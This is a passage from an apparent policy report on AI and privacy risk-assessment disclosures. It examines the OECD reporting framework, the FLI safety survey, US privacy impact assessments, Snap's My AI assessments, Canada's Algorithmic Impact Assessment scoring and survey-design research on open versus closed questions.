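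More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new form, and the OECD had listed 35 reports from 2026 by late November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere had submitted theirs. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged but weren't yet on the list. The OECD accepts reports at any time and will use those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

The OECD's early analyses draw on the 31 reports submitted between June and September. Its *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying risks from agents. Only eight described assessments that cover the agent's surroundings, such as the tools and data it can access, as well as the model. One of the clearest descriptions came from a business with fewer than ten employees, which checks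 each AI tool for "what it could do without human action".

A structured form makes such counts easier to produce, but they measure what organisations report, not what they do. They also don't show whether the free text has improved. At least 15 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, filed reports in both 2025 and 2026, so a researcher could score each organisation's two reports for disclosure quality. But new laws took effect between the two rounds and the companies' own practices changed, which might explain any improvement.

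### A survey with graded answers

Outside the Hiroshima process, some organizations score developers despite the objections. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies using evidence that seven experts reviewed. Its criteria for the companies' safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ranking of them. A safety framework is the document in which a developer explains how it will manage the most severe risks from its models.

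In April 2026 the Institute sent the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Most of the 34 questions are multiple choice, often with room to comment. Several use an anchored scale, in which each option describes a concrete practice. The companies knew that the Institute would publish their answers and that the experts would consider them when grading.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai responded to the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The five that responded also took the top five places in the overall ranking. This is partly because responding is one of the 37 indicators behind the grades, and because a company that shares little gives the experts less to reward.

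One question was about how far each company had put its safety framework into practice. Respondents had to choose the highest level that accurately described their current state.

| Company | Level chosen | What the company added |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Published and fully implemented | A statement that everything required by the policy and the risks detected so far is in operation, with links |
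| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented | Nothing |
| Meta | Published and substantially implemented | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | Nothing |
| Z.ai | No framework published yet | Nothing |

A reader can compare the five companies in a few seconds, which is impossible with 24 essays of different scope. But the table doesn't rank the companies by safety, because each one judged itself against its own framework, and a modest framework is easier to implement fully than an ambitious one. Anthropic and Meta chose an option that also asked them to name the missing elements and give a timetable, but their published answers include neither.

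The options did draw out some unflattering facts. Another question was whether a company has a written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI chose "No policy". Google DeepMind chose "Other" and quoted its framework: "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" in certain circumstances. This is easy to recognize as weaker than a requirement because the next option on the scale described a policy that "mandates prompt disclosure" to a regulator.

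OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after the model was widely used inside the company. It could easily have left that out of an answer to an open question about testing. The Institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins. Companies that object to scoring fear this kind of consequence, though OpenAI still tied for the highest grade in risk assessment.

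A comment can also correct the impression that a ticked option gives. The Institute asked whether companies had released the same version of their model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind ticked the option for having made further changes and described all of them in the model's documentation. In the comment box, it added that the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro had left out some very minor changes, and that its full reports, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, gave more detail.

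Companies could still avoid the scale by choosing "Other". OpenAI did this when asked what level of safety testing it required before broad internal use. It wrote two paragraphs about the dangers of such use and its system for monitoring coding agents, but didn't state whether its requirements were as strict as those for public releases, which the options were meant to establish. Another company simply ticked the option for less stringent requirements. Anthropic chose "Other" on emergency response and referred readers to its policies and transparency hub, much as it had done in its Hiroshima response a year earlier.

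The Institute itself created one of these ways to avoid answering. Companies could state that their whistleblowing policies hadn't changed since the previous year and skip the rest of that section, the longest in the survey. Google DeepMind and Z.ai both did so, so readers have to look up their answers in the previous edition.

Z.ai, which has no published safety framework, ticked all five listed emergency response measures, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. The company may have all five in place, or it may have ticked them out of acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes regardless of the question. The Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

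## What do the privacy impact assessments already filed show?

Privacy law has required organisations to assess their own risks in writing for much longer than AI law has. An impact assessment is a document, written before or during a project, that sets out the project's likely harms and the measures against them. Since 2003, US federal agencies have had to write them for new computer systems that hold personal information, and since 2018, organisations in the EU and the UK have had to do so for high-risk uses of personal data. The organisation that wants to launch the system also describes what could go wrong with it, as with a frontier risk report.

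### What the two kinds of assessment contain

Under the E-Government Act of 2002, a US agency must complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before it develops or buys technology that handles information about identifiable people. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies, issued guidance in 2003 on what a PIA should contain. According to *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008), an agency has to describe the system, evaluate the threats to privacy, discuss alternatives, name measures to reduce the risks and justify the final design.

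The agency must also state which choices it made "as a result of performing the PIA". This is a good question because an agency that assessed a finished system would have to answer "none" or invent something. But the guidance allows the depth of a PIA to vary with the size of the system and the sensitivity of the data, so an agency can decide that a short one will do. Agencies should normally publish their PIAs unless that would raise security concerns or reveal sensitive information, according to *Federal Agency Privacy Programs*, a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

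The European equivalent is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), set out in Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit. A DPIA must systematically describe how and why the organisation will use the data, assess whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and list the measures against those risks. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts using the data.

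The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), so most aren't public, and outsiders generally see only those that an organisation or regulator chooses to release. The American assessments that outsiders can read were written by government agencies for the public. The confidential reports that frontier developers send to the EU's AI Office and to California are more like the European DPIAs.

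### One legal duty, two departments

Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two US departments assessed the same basic technology, a chip that a scanner can read by radio from a distance. The State Department wanted every passport to contain a chip holding the owner's photograph and printed details. Its published PIA was about a page and a half long and didn't mention the radio technology, identify any privacy risk, discuss alternatives or describe any tests.

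The department knew more about the privacy risks than it wrote in the PIA. Documents released later show that officials were discussing "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the owner's knowledge, as early as January 2003. They didn't order tests until February 2005, several months after finishing the PIA. In its proposed rule, the department rejected encryption on the grounds that the chip held only what anyone could read on the passport's data page. After criticism, it added shielding to the cover, a locking code and encryption, and the passport came out a year late. The published PIA was a summary. Bamberger and Mulligan couldn't establish whether a longer one existed, and thought it quite possible that the department had never written one.

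The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to put similar chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry across land borders, as part of its US-VISIT programme. Its two PIAs were 8 and 33 pages long. They described the system's architecture, data flows and access limits, and charted the threats and countermeasures. OMB's guidance made PIAs optional when the data was about foreigners, so DHS could have skipped them. DHS also met privacy and immigration groups, and changed later PIAs and the design in response to their comments.

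DHS abandoned the chips in 2007 because they couldn't be used to verify that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process contributed greatly to this decision, although the chips had also proved unreliable in tests at the border.

They offer three explanations for the difference, none of them the wording of the questions, which was the same for both departments. One is the status of the person in charge. Congress had required DHS to have a privacy officer, and its first, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the head of the department. She stopped DHS and the White House from editing her office's PIAs. At the State Department, the senior official responsible for privacy also ran administration. The second explanation is expertise. Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and other privacy specialists, and placed privacy officers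 inside operating units, including US-VISIT itself. The third is an outside committee of privacy and security experts, to which DHS officials had to explain their projects.

The committee probably had little influence on the two PIAs, because DHS published both in 2004 and didn't announce the committee's first members until February 2005. The other explanations are plausible, but they rest on two cases and partly on an interview with Kelly. DHS was also a new department, so its privacy office had fewer established habits to overcome.

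DHS did poorly on coverage. It had no compliant PIA for 76% of the systems that needed one, according to OMB's 2006 figures, which agencies reported themselves. The State Department reported complete or current PIAs for 151% of its systems, an impossible figure that arose because agencies used the terms differently. Ranking departments by these figures would have put State far ahead of DHS, even though State's passport PIA was a page and a half long.

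The Center for Democracy and Technology told a Senate committee that most of the State Department's PIAs were one or two pages long, while PIAs at some other agencies, such as DHS, ran to 25 to 35 pages (CDT (2008)). DHS had continued to write longer PIAs after Kelly, who first championed them, left the department. Length doesn't prove quality, but a page or two leaves little room for the threats, alternatives and reasons that the guidance calls for.

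### What agencies admit about their own assessments

GAO surveyed 24 major agencies for its 2022 report. Twenty-two said that privacy impact assessments (PIAs) were generally beneficial for managing privacy risks, and 20 said they were generally beneficial for system design. But only six said they always started a PIA early enough to affect the design. The other 18 said "sometimes", and one explained that it often wrote PIAs when a system was mostly or wholly complete. Because the agencies were judging their own work, their statements about starting late are more credible than their statements about the benefits.

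Some systems never get an assessment, a problem that better questions on the form can't fix. Twelve agencies said that their privacy staff only sometimes knew about every system that needed a PIA, and one said that its staff never did. In 2021, GAO found that 13 of 14 agencies didn't know which outside facial recognition systems their employees were using. One of them, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, still hadn't assessed the risks of such systems by March 2026, according to the follow-up to GAO (2021).

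Staffing is another common weakness. Twenty-one of the 24 agencies reported trouble finding enough resources for privacy work, and half had also made their chief information officer or deputy chief information officer the senior official for privacy. Thirteen said they couldn't always hold the offices that run systems accountable for completing PIAs.

Three agencies wanted a more standardised template so that PIAs would contain consistent information. OMB staff replied that a PIA is not a "check-the-box" or "one-size-fits-all" tool. GAO recommended that OMB at least help agencies share good practice. GAO's *Privacy* (2022), the web page that tracks the recommendations, reports that OMB had provided no evidence of doing so as of March 2024.

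AI has made the lack of common instructions a bigger problem. The 12 experts GAO consulted for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that agencies are unsure how much they must involve the public when they assess AI systems. As a result, agencies may be writing inconsistent PIAs and putting AI into use before dealing with the privacy problems. GAO has recommended that OMB address how PIAs should cover the particular risks of AI.

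GAO's 2022 survey measured what agencies say about PIAs, not how complete or detailed the documents are. Bamberger and Mulligan report that an earlier GAO review, in 2005, did examine some PIAs. It found inadequate ones for data-mining projects at three agencies, including the IRS, and none for the FBI's project. These documents are too few to show which questions tend to get thin answers across the government. Finding that out would require coding a large sample of published PIAs against OMB's list of required contents.

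### Snap's five attempts

The most useful record for AI comes from the UK. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, wrote five versions of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for My AI, its chatbot built on OpenAI's models. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, rejected the first four in a provisional finding and accepted the fifth. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) explains both judgments, making it a rare record of a generative AI risk assessment before and after it was revised to the regulator's satisfaction.

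Snap began to consider a generative AI feature in January 2023. Its first DPIA was dated 24 February, three days before it launched My AI for paying subscribers. A second version followed on 13 April, six days before all UK users got the chatbot. Over the first seven weeks, about 35% of My AI's daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17.

The ICO had trouble obtaining Snap's assessment. When it asked informally, Snap declined, called the assessment a "live document" and offered instead to answer eight questions from an ICO blog post. The ICO issued a formal demand on 19 May, the date of the third version. A week later Snap sent a fourth version, and then sent redacted copies of the first three. It provided complete copies on 5 June, after the ICO insisted.

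In October the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had broken the law. It proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had confirmed in writing that the company's DPIA was compliant. Snap submitted the fifth version of the DPIA less than seven weeks later.

| What Article 35 requires | The first four versions | The fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the data use | No clear retention periods, no user numbers and little on how conversations fed advertising | A step-by-step account of what goes to OpenAI and to Microsoft, the advertising supplier, with retention periods and user numbers |
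| Necessity and proportionality | No analysis of how a chatbot differs from a search box | A comparison of the two, including whether users would reveal more to a chatbot |
| Risks | A table of one-word ratings without reasons | Seven risks with reasons for each rating, and a separate assessment for teenagers |
| Measures | Internal policies cited but not explained, and no measures specific to teenagers in the first two versions | An explanation of each measure and its effect, and of the alternatives that Snap rejected |

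Some of the early answers were performative. Snap wrote that its policies on limiting data virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking users' conversations, but it didn't say what the policies were or how they worked. Other answers were out of date. The first three versions of the DPIA cited an in-app notice that told users not to share confidential information. Snap later removed that instruction without giving a reason in the DPIA, despite evidence that users were telling the chatbot personal details such as their ethnicity and sexual orientation.

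All four early versions of Snap's assessment rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted". A high remaining risk would have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before the launch, which it hadn't done. Snap said that the rating was a mistake, and a senior executive signed a witness statement that the true conclusion had been "medium". Staff had carried the error from one version to the next without noticing it, much as companies that Willimack and Nichols studied repeated old mistakes in their census forms.

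The ICO accepted this explanation but noted that the error had remained through four rounds of a process that Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous". The DPIA gave no reasoning beside the rating, so someone reading only that document couldn't have told whether the rating was a typing error or a considered judgement. The episode also shows the danger of attaching a legal duty to one point on a scale, which gives a company a reason to choose the point below. In the fifth version, Snap rates no remaining risk above medium. That may be accurate, but a regulator would need to see the reasons to judge.

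The fifth version of Snap's assessment supplies them. For the risk that teenagers wouldn't understand how My AI uses their data, Snap rated the likelihood "probable", the severity "significant" and the overall risk "high", then explained why its measures reduced the risk to "low". It also assessed the chatbot against each of the 15 principles in the ICO's code for services that children use. Its measures for teenagers included giving OpenAI's model the user's age group and letting parents see whether their child was using the chatbot.

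Snap also changed the product a little. It rewrote the in-app notice in December 2023 and later told the ICO that parents could switch My AI off. The ICO closed the case in May 2024 and called it a "warning shot for industry" (ICO (2024)).

The ICO judged whether Snap's written assessment addressed the risks properly and made no finding on whether its conclusions were right. For example, Snap argued that people would probably be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine. The ICO treated this as evidence that Snap had considered the question, but said it wasn't endorsing the answer. The fifth version of the assessment is much more complete and specific than the others, but nobody has shown that it is more accurate.

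The improvement also doesn't prove that Snap thought harder about the risks. The company told the ICO that its detailed assessments were in internal documents, which the early DPIAs listed under "Resources". If that is true, the ICO partly obtained a fuller account of work Snap had already done. That would still help a regulator, which can't act on analysis it hasn't seen.

### How much was due to the format?

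The two American departments had the same instructions, so the format can't explain why one wrote so much more than the other, but it can explain why the State Department's omissions were easy to overlook. Readers of a few paragraphs of continuous prose may not notice that the section on alternatives is missing, whereas a form with a box for alternatives would have shown a blank. To avoid leaving the box blank, the department would have had to write something, though its answer might have been just as uninformative.

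Snap's DPIAs offer better evidence about format, because the company, the product and the law stayed the same across versions. The early versions already had ratings for likelihood, severity and overall risk, but the ICO learned very little from them. The fifth version kept the ratings and added a reason for each, the expected effect of each measure and the options that Snap had rejected. A designer can copy those three additions. But Snap wrote them after the ICO had listed its objections and threatened to stop the chatbot's use of UK data, and Snap had outside lawyers by then. The same boxes on a blank form, with no threat, might have produced much less.

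The timing of an assessment matters whatever the form looks like. According to DHS, even the US-VISIT assessment first appeared on 4 January 2004, when the system was first deployed. Signatories of the EU's Code face a similar temptation to assess late, because their Model Report is due only by the time the model goes on the market. A form could expose late assessments by asking when the work began and which design decisions were still open then.

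Outside review has the longest record in environmental law. US agencies have had to write environmental impact statements, the rough model for PIAs, since 1970. Many agencies resisted at first, and Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the later improvement to courts that blocked projects and a White House council that pressed agencies to comply. The council also issued three increasingly detailed sets of guidelines, so agencies got better instructions and stricter review at about the same time. By contrast, nobody had challenged a PIA in court when Bamberger and Mulligan wrote in 2008.

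Snap resembles a frontier developer more closely than a government department does, since it was launching a chatbot quickly in a competitive market. But it is a single case, and it became public because the ICO had found fault. Privacy assessments also deal with familiar questions, such as who receives the data and how long they keep it. A developer estimating whether its model could help someone build a weapon has to rely more on judgment, so asking for its reasons may matter even more, but those reasons will be harder to check.

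Unpublished assessments may contain more than published ones, or less. An organisation writing privately can include security details and unflattering results that it would never post online. It can also write less because no journalist or campaigner will read the document, and Snap's early versions show how little a private assessment can contain. Drafts are even harder to study. In 2006 a US court refused to make an agency release draft PIAs, on the grounds that they preceded the agency's decision, so researchers usually can't see what a department removed before publication.

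## What do the algorithmic impact assessments already filed show?

Since 2019, Canadian federal departments have had to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and publish the result when they automate decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or an unemployment benefit. Most of the AIA's questions are closed, whereas the privacy assessments in the previous section were mainly prose, so the filings give some idea of what a regulator can learn from fixed answers and scores. However, they come from government departments, which probably have less to lose than a company by admitting a high risk.

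### From answers to a risk level

The current form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (measures that reduce the risk), according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026. Riskier answers earn more points, up to a maximum raw impact score of 169. Questions about data and the effects of the decision account for 107 of those 169 points. The mitigation answers are scored separately, up to a maximum of 77.

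A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has 15% deducted from its raw score. Otherwise, its final score is the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) anything higher.

PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant that would help Canada's procurement department clear a backlog of public servants' pay problems. PSPC used an earlier version of the form, which had maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide of the time. Its risk answers came to 54 points, including three because the project is under intense public scrutiny and four because the assistant's work requires judgement. Its mitigation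 answers came to 37 points, or 80.4% of the maximum, so the form deducted 15% from the risk score, leaving 45.9, which it rounded to 46. That is about 37% of 126, which makes the assistant a Level II system.

PSPC's 37 points were the lowest whole number that earned the deduction. The deduction made no difference, because the original 54 points (43%) would also have meant Level II. Most of the 37 points were for promises, because the project was still at the design stage and PSPC was answering questions that began "Will you", such as whether the audit trail would record every recommendation. The Secretariat tells departments to complete the form again before they put the system into use, when they should be able to report what they have done.

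The deduction can change a system's level when its score is near a boundary. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 169 on the current form, or 56%, which is Level III. The department gets no deduction with 61 mitigation points but the full deduction with 62, which lowers the score to 48% and moves the system to Level II. One more "yes" about a documented process could therefore spare the department Level III's stricter requirements.

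Another weakness is that the instructions from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tell departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where the department gets no credit, but on risk questions a department that never looked into a danger can get a lower risk score than one that looked and found it. A revision in spring 2025 reduced the problem by adding "unsure" as an option for a few questions, including whether the training data represent the people the system serves. Departments that choose it have to explain why, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

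### One model, two risk levels

When someone on unemployment insurance reports new information, officials may have to recalculate the benefit. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorts old recalculations by whether the benefit would rise, fall or stay the same, so that the department can close the ones that wouldn't change anything. The department also assessed a closely related model, possibly the same one, on the next version of the form, and both assessments list the same analyst.

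| | Earlier version of the form | Later version of the form |
|---|---|---|
| Under intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes (3 points) | No (0 points) |
| Connects to other IT systems? | No (0 points) | Yes (4 points) |
| Loss if the model wrongly closes an underpaid claim | $300 median, $900 average | No amount given |
| Raw and final score | 27 | 30 |
| Level | II | I |
| Outside expert review | Required | Not required |

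The later score of 30 is 23.8% of the maximum, just below the boundary for Level II. If the department had again answered that the project was under intense scrutiny, the score would have been 33, or 26.2%, and the system would have been Level II. The department would then have needed an expert review with published findings and a plain-language notice to the people affected.

The two assessments show that a level can depend on a single matter of opinion. They don't show that anybody manipulated the score. The department also changed another answer in a way that counted against it by four points, which someone aiming for Level I would have avoided. The two versions of the form awarded points differently, and the deployments may have differed too. Neither version had a box for explaining the answer about scrutiny, so a reader can't tell why it changed.

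Nobody seems to have tested whether Canadian scores cluster just below the boundaries between levels. A researcher could convert every published score into a percentage of the maximum for its version of the form, but with a few dozen filings at most, spread over four levels, a cluster would be hard to distinguish from chance. In one filing, the department does not seem to have adjusted its answers to lower its score. IRCC (2023), the immigration department, reported 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points, and took no deduction. If it used the same version of the form as PSPC, it was two points short of qualifying for one.

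Adjusting answers would be easy. The online form displays the score as the user fills it in, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invites departments to use the form as many times as they need. A team can use this feedback to make its design safer or just to get a lower score. If the Secretariat collected drafts, they would distinguish these two uses better than final scores do.

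### What the text boxes add

The form's risk section had five explanation boxes in the earlier unemployment filing and sixteen in the later one. The department answered six of the sixteen with the same paragraph, about how the model "aims to reduce the backlog of recalculation work items". It gave that paragraph as the public benefit, as the reason for choosing automation, and as the reason the effects on people's rights, and on their equality, dignity and privacy, would be small. The paragraph doesn't explain why those effects would be small. This is an example of what Krosnick calls strong satisficing. The later filing also left out the most useful facts from the earlier one.

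The later filing leaves out the size of the possible losses and the fact that only about 10% of recalculations change the benefit. Both filings report that the model identifies claims with no change with 90% accuracy, but labelling every claim "no change" would also be right about 90% of the time. Depending on what the department meant by accuracy, the model may be no better than that, and someone who read only the later filing would have no reason to suspect this.

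The closed questions worked better in some respects. In both filings, the department admitted that the system couldn't give reasons for its decisions, that users had no way to send feedback, and that it had consulted nobody outside government. A reader can find these admissions in a minute or two, and the department could easily have left them out of an essay. The "yes" answers are less helpful. The department earned two points for having a documented process to test its data for bias, but it didn't publish the process or say what the tests had found.

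Some contradictions also remained in the filings. The later filing earned a mitigation point for using information in a closed system, which the form defines as one with no connection to any other system. But elsewhere in the filing, the department stated that the model would interface with other IT systems. A simple automatic check would have caught the inconsistency.

PSPC wrote much fuller explanations, which show that the benefits it expected raised its raw score. It rated the assistant's effect on health and well-being as "moderate", which the Secretariat counts as a risk, so the answer added two points instead of one. Its reasons were all benefits, such as less repetitive work and lower stress for the pay staff. Without the text box, anyone comparing scores would have assumed that the assistant might harm somebody. PSPC also rated the effect on people's economic interests as little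 to none, although the assistant is meant to help fix public servants' pay.

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, criticised an older Canadian filing for yes-or-no questions that left no room to elaborate. They also objected that departments only had to state whether they had a process for handling unexpected effects, and thought the form might be little more than a "bureaucratic rubber stamp". The 2025 revision addresses part of this criticism. Departments now have to summarise many of these processes or link to them, and explain a "no" to several questions about testing and consultation. The revision also drops the question "Are stakes of the decisions very high?" But the question about public scrutiny still allows only a yes or no.

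The unemployment filing is a reason for caution about the extra boxes, since the same department had already filled a longer form with repeated text. No study seems to have compared filings from before and after the 2025 revision, though doing so would be worthwhile because the form is public and the same departments keep filing.

### How many departments have filed?

Five years after the directive took effect, departments had published only 18 assessments, according to researchers writing in The Conversation in spring 2024. An independent register listed 303 uses of AI in Canadian government agencies at the time. The immigration department accounted for a large share of the assessments, with seven published by December 2023, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary inquiry.

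The latest published count of Canada's algorithmic impact assessments seems to be 22, from August 2024, in Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a World Privacy Forum article. Departments have published at least four more since then. The Open Government Portal lists one from November 2024 on a border app that uses facial recognition. Filings followed on employer inspections in June 2025 and passport photographs in August 2025, then GC HR and Pay's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026) in March 2026. That makes at least 26, assuming no department has withdrawn one.

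Dividing 18 by 303 does not give a compliance rate, because the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions, and many government uses of AI, such as translation software, do neither. Nobody outside the government can tell how many assessments are missing, because nobody outside it knows how many systems should have one. A regulator of frontier AI could count missing assessments more easily, because it deals with only a few companies, whose main models are publicly known. It would have the same difficulty with models that companies use only internally.

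The filings have been useful to some readers. Kaye spoke to Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who uses them as his main public source on the systems that sort his clients' applications. Tao was most struck by an analysis, attached to one filing, of how a work permit tool affected people of different sexes and ages. The analysis helped lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin influence how IRCC categorises applicants. But IRCC warned in its 2023 filing that it might withhold a system's rules to protect the integrity of the immigration system, so a published filing doesn't guarantee that readers learn how a system decides.

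Officials at the Secretariat told Kaye that the quality of the assessments varies but has improved. They credit the improvement to teams that include lawyers and subject specialists, whereas IT departments often completed the early assessments alone. They also think departments write better assessments when they consult the Secretariat, which is optional. These officials run the process, and nobody has published scores for disclosure quality that would confirm their views.

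### What Canada's AI register leaves out

In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of its AI systems, which is broader but much less detailed than the collection of assessments. Das, Tessono and colleagues studied all 409 entries, from 42 organisations, in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). About 86% of the systems were for government employees. Entries typically described what a system could do and how it would save time, but nearly a quarter didn't specify what data the system used.

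The entries rarely explained how employees learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many described tasks that inevitably involve mistakes, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning any risk or limitation. One border system draws on 28 banks of personal information to flag travellers and goods. The register contains almost nothing about how officers review those flags, so readers can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically leads to a search. Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments in the register. Chinook, a well-known and controversial tool for processing visa applications, doesn't appear under that name.

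The register's design probably explains some of these gaps. The fields that Das and colleagues list include capabilities, data sources, results and vendor, but not error rates or staff training. According to the OECD, the government also assembled this early version from existing material, including impact assessments and replies to parliamentary questions. A fact may therefore be missing because no one asked the department for it. Das and colleagues interpreted the entries by hand and didn't measure how often different readers would classify them the same way, so their figures for blank fields are more reliable than their wider conclusion that registers risk turning accountability into a performance.

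### Students try three forms

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, asked 38 university students what it was like to fill in an impact assessment form. The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Each team had most of an 80-minute class to complete one of three forms. Canada's AIA and a form from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council had mostly closed questions, while Microsoft's had mostly open ones. Half of the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot as a general-purpose product, and the other half assessed it as a job interviewer.

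The students criticized both open and closed questions. Open questions gave them freedom, but one student pointed out that answer quality would depend on the "reliability and creativity" of whoever filled in the form. Another couldn't tell what a good short answer should contain. Closed questions hid distinctions, and some forced students to pick one option when several might apply. Students who used Canada's form often didn't understand how it produced its score. One wanted to see "what alternative choices would result in a lower score", perhaps to improve the product, though a department could use the same feature just to lower its score.

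A student who had used the Canadian form noticed the same weakness that Mehta and colleagues did. Many mitigation questions were about whether a procedure existed, and any in-house procedure was enough to satisfy them.

The forms also influenced which dangers the students thought of. All five students who named stereotyping as a top concern after the exercise had used Microsoft's form, which specifically mentions it. Several who had used the American form worried about children, and only that form had a question about them. Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. A specific question can evidently bring a risk to mind, which suggests that a developer may overlook a risk that isn't on the form.

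Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot, especially those using Canada's form, complained that parts of the forms didn't fit. The Canadian form requires assessors to name the decision the system will support, but a general-purpose model might support thousands. A regulator therefore couldn't give Canada's questions to a frontier developer unchanged. It would have to ask what the model can do and how the developer limits it.

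Johnson and Heidari studied the students' opinions and concerns, not the quality of the completed forms, and they ran no significance tests. The students also had nothing to hide. The students' complaints are a good guide to where conscientious people get stuck, but they can't show which type of question would get fuller answers from a reluctant company.

### New York City's missing audits

A form is no use if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. But it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, so an employer can conclude that its tool is exempt if a recruiter gives other factors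 at least as much weight as the tool's output.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no tool that it covers, or decided that their tool wasn't covered, and an outsider can't tell which. An employer whose audit went badly also has a reason to interpret the law as narrowly as possible.

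Frontier developers have less discretion where the law sets a computation threshold, and more where they must judge for themselves whether an incident is serious enough to report. New York City could have made it much easier to tell why some employers were silent by requiring each one to file a single line stating whether it uses a hiring tool and, if so, why the law doesn't apply.

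## Do open text questions draw out more?

Most risk questions that frontier developers answer call for open text. This lets a company report a danger that the regulator didn't think to ask about. It also lets the company give a paragraph that would fit any question, as Canada's employment department did six times in one filing. Survey experiments show fairly clearly what open questions gain and lose with ordinary respondents. For companies with lawyers, the annual reports in which American businesses must describe their own risks are better evidence.

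### What lists and blank boxes each miss

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared open and closed questions in split-ballot experiments published in 1979. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes one about what people would most prefer in a job. Some respondents chose from a card with five options, and others answered in their own words.

| Preference | Chose it from the card | Gave a similar answer in their own words |
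|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Something that wasn't on the card | About 1% | Nearly 60% |

The card may have had the wrong options, so Schuman and Presser built a new list from the open answers and tried twice more. The new options still covered only 58% of what people said in their own words.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports the same pattern in a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election. When voters heard a list of five issues, 58% said that the economy had mattered most to them, compared with 35% of those who had no list. Only 8% of voters with the list named an issue outside it, though they were free to, compared with 43% of those without it. An "other" box at the end of a checklist is therefore weak protection against an incomplete list. If a regulator lists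 four kinds of attack on a model's safeguards, a developer may well never mention a fifth.

Open answers aren't automatically more accurate, though. Someone who didn't mention advancement may want it but not have thought of it at that moment. Kalton and Schuman cite indirect evidence that a well-constructed list sometimes classifies people more accurately. A list also gives every respondent the same reminders, which is why students in Johnson and Heidari's exercise worried about stereotyping mainly when their form mentioned it. A developer's staff have more time to remember, but they can still overlook a danger that nobody on the team works on.

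Open questions also get more blanks. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* examined 92 open questions from the center's online surveys. On average, about 18% of respondents skipped them, compared with 1% to 2% for closed questions. Median non-response was about three times as high for the questions that demanded the most thought as for the easiest ones. The highest rate, 52%, was for a question about whether "any other measures" would do a lot to reduce racial inequality, though that may be because the question was hard, not because it was a catch-all. Still, a regulator who ends a form with "Are there any other risks?" should expect many companies to leave it blank, or to write "none" if the portal doesn't allow blanks.

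### The box and the sentence above it

The simplest way to ask for a longer answer is to provide a bigger box. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009), in *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, tested this on undergraduates at Washington State University, randomly giving them a small box or one twice the size. They counted the words in each answer and the themes, meaning separate points that answered the question. One student took 45 words to say that the people at the university had a lot of school spirit, which counted as one theme.

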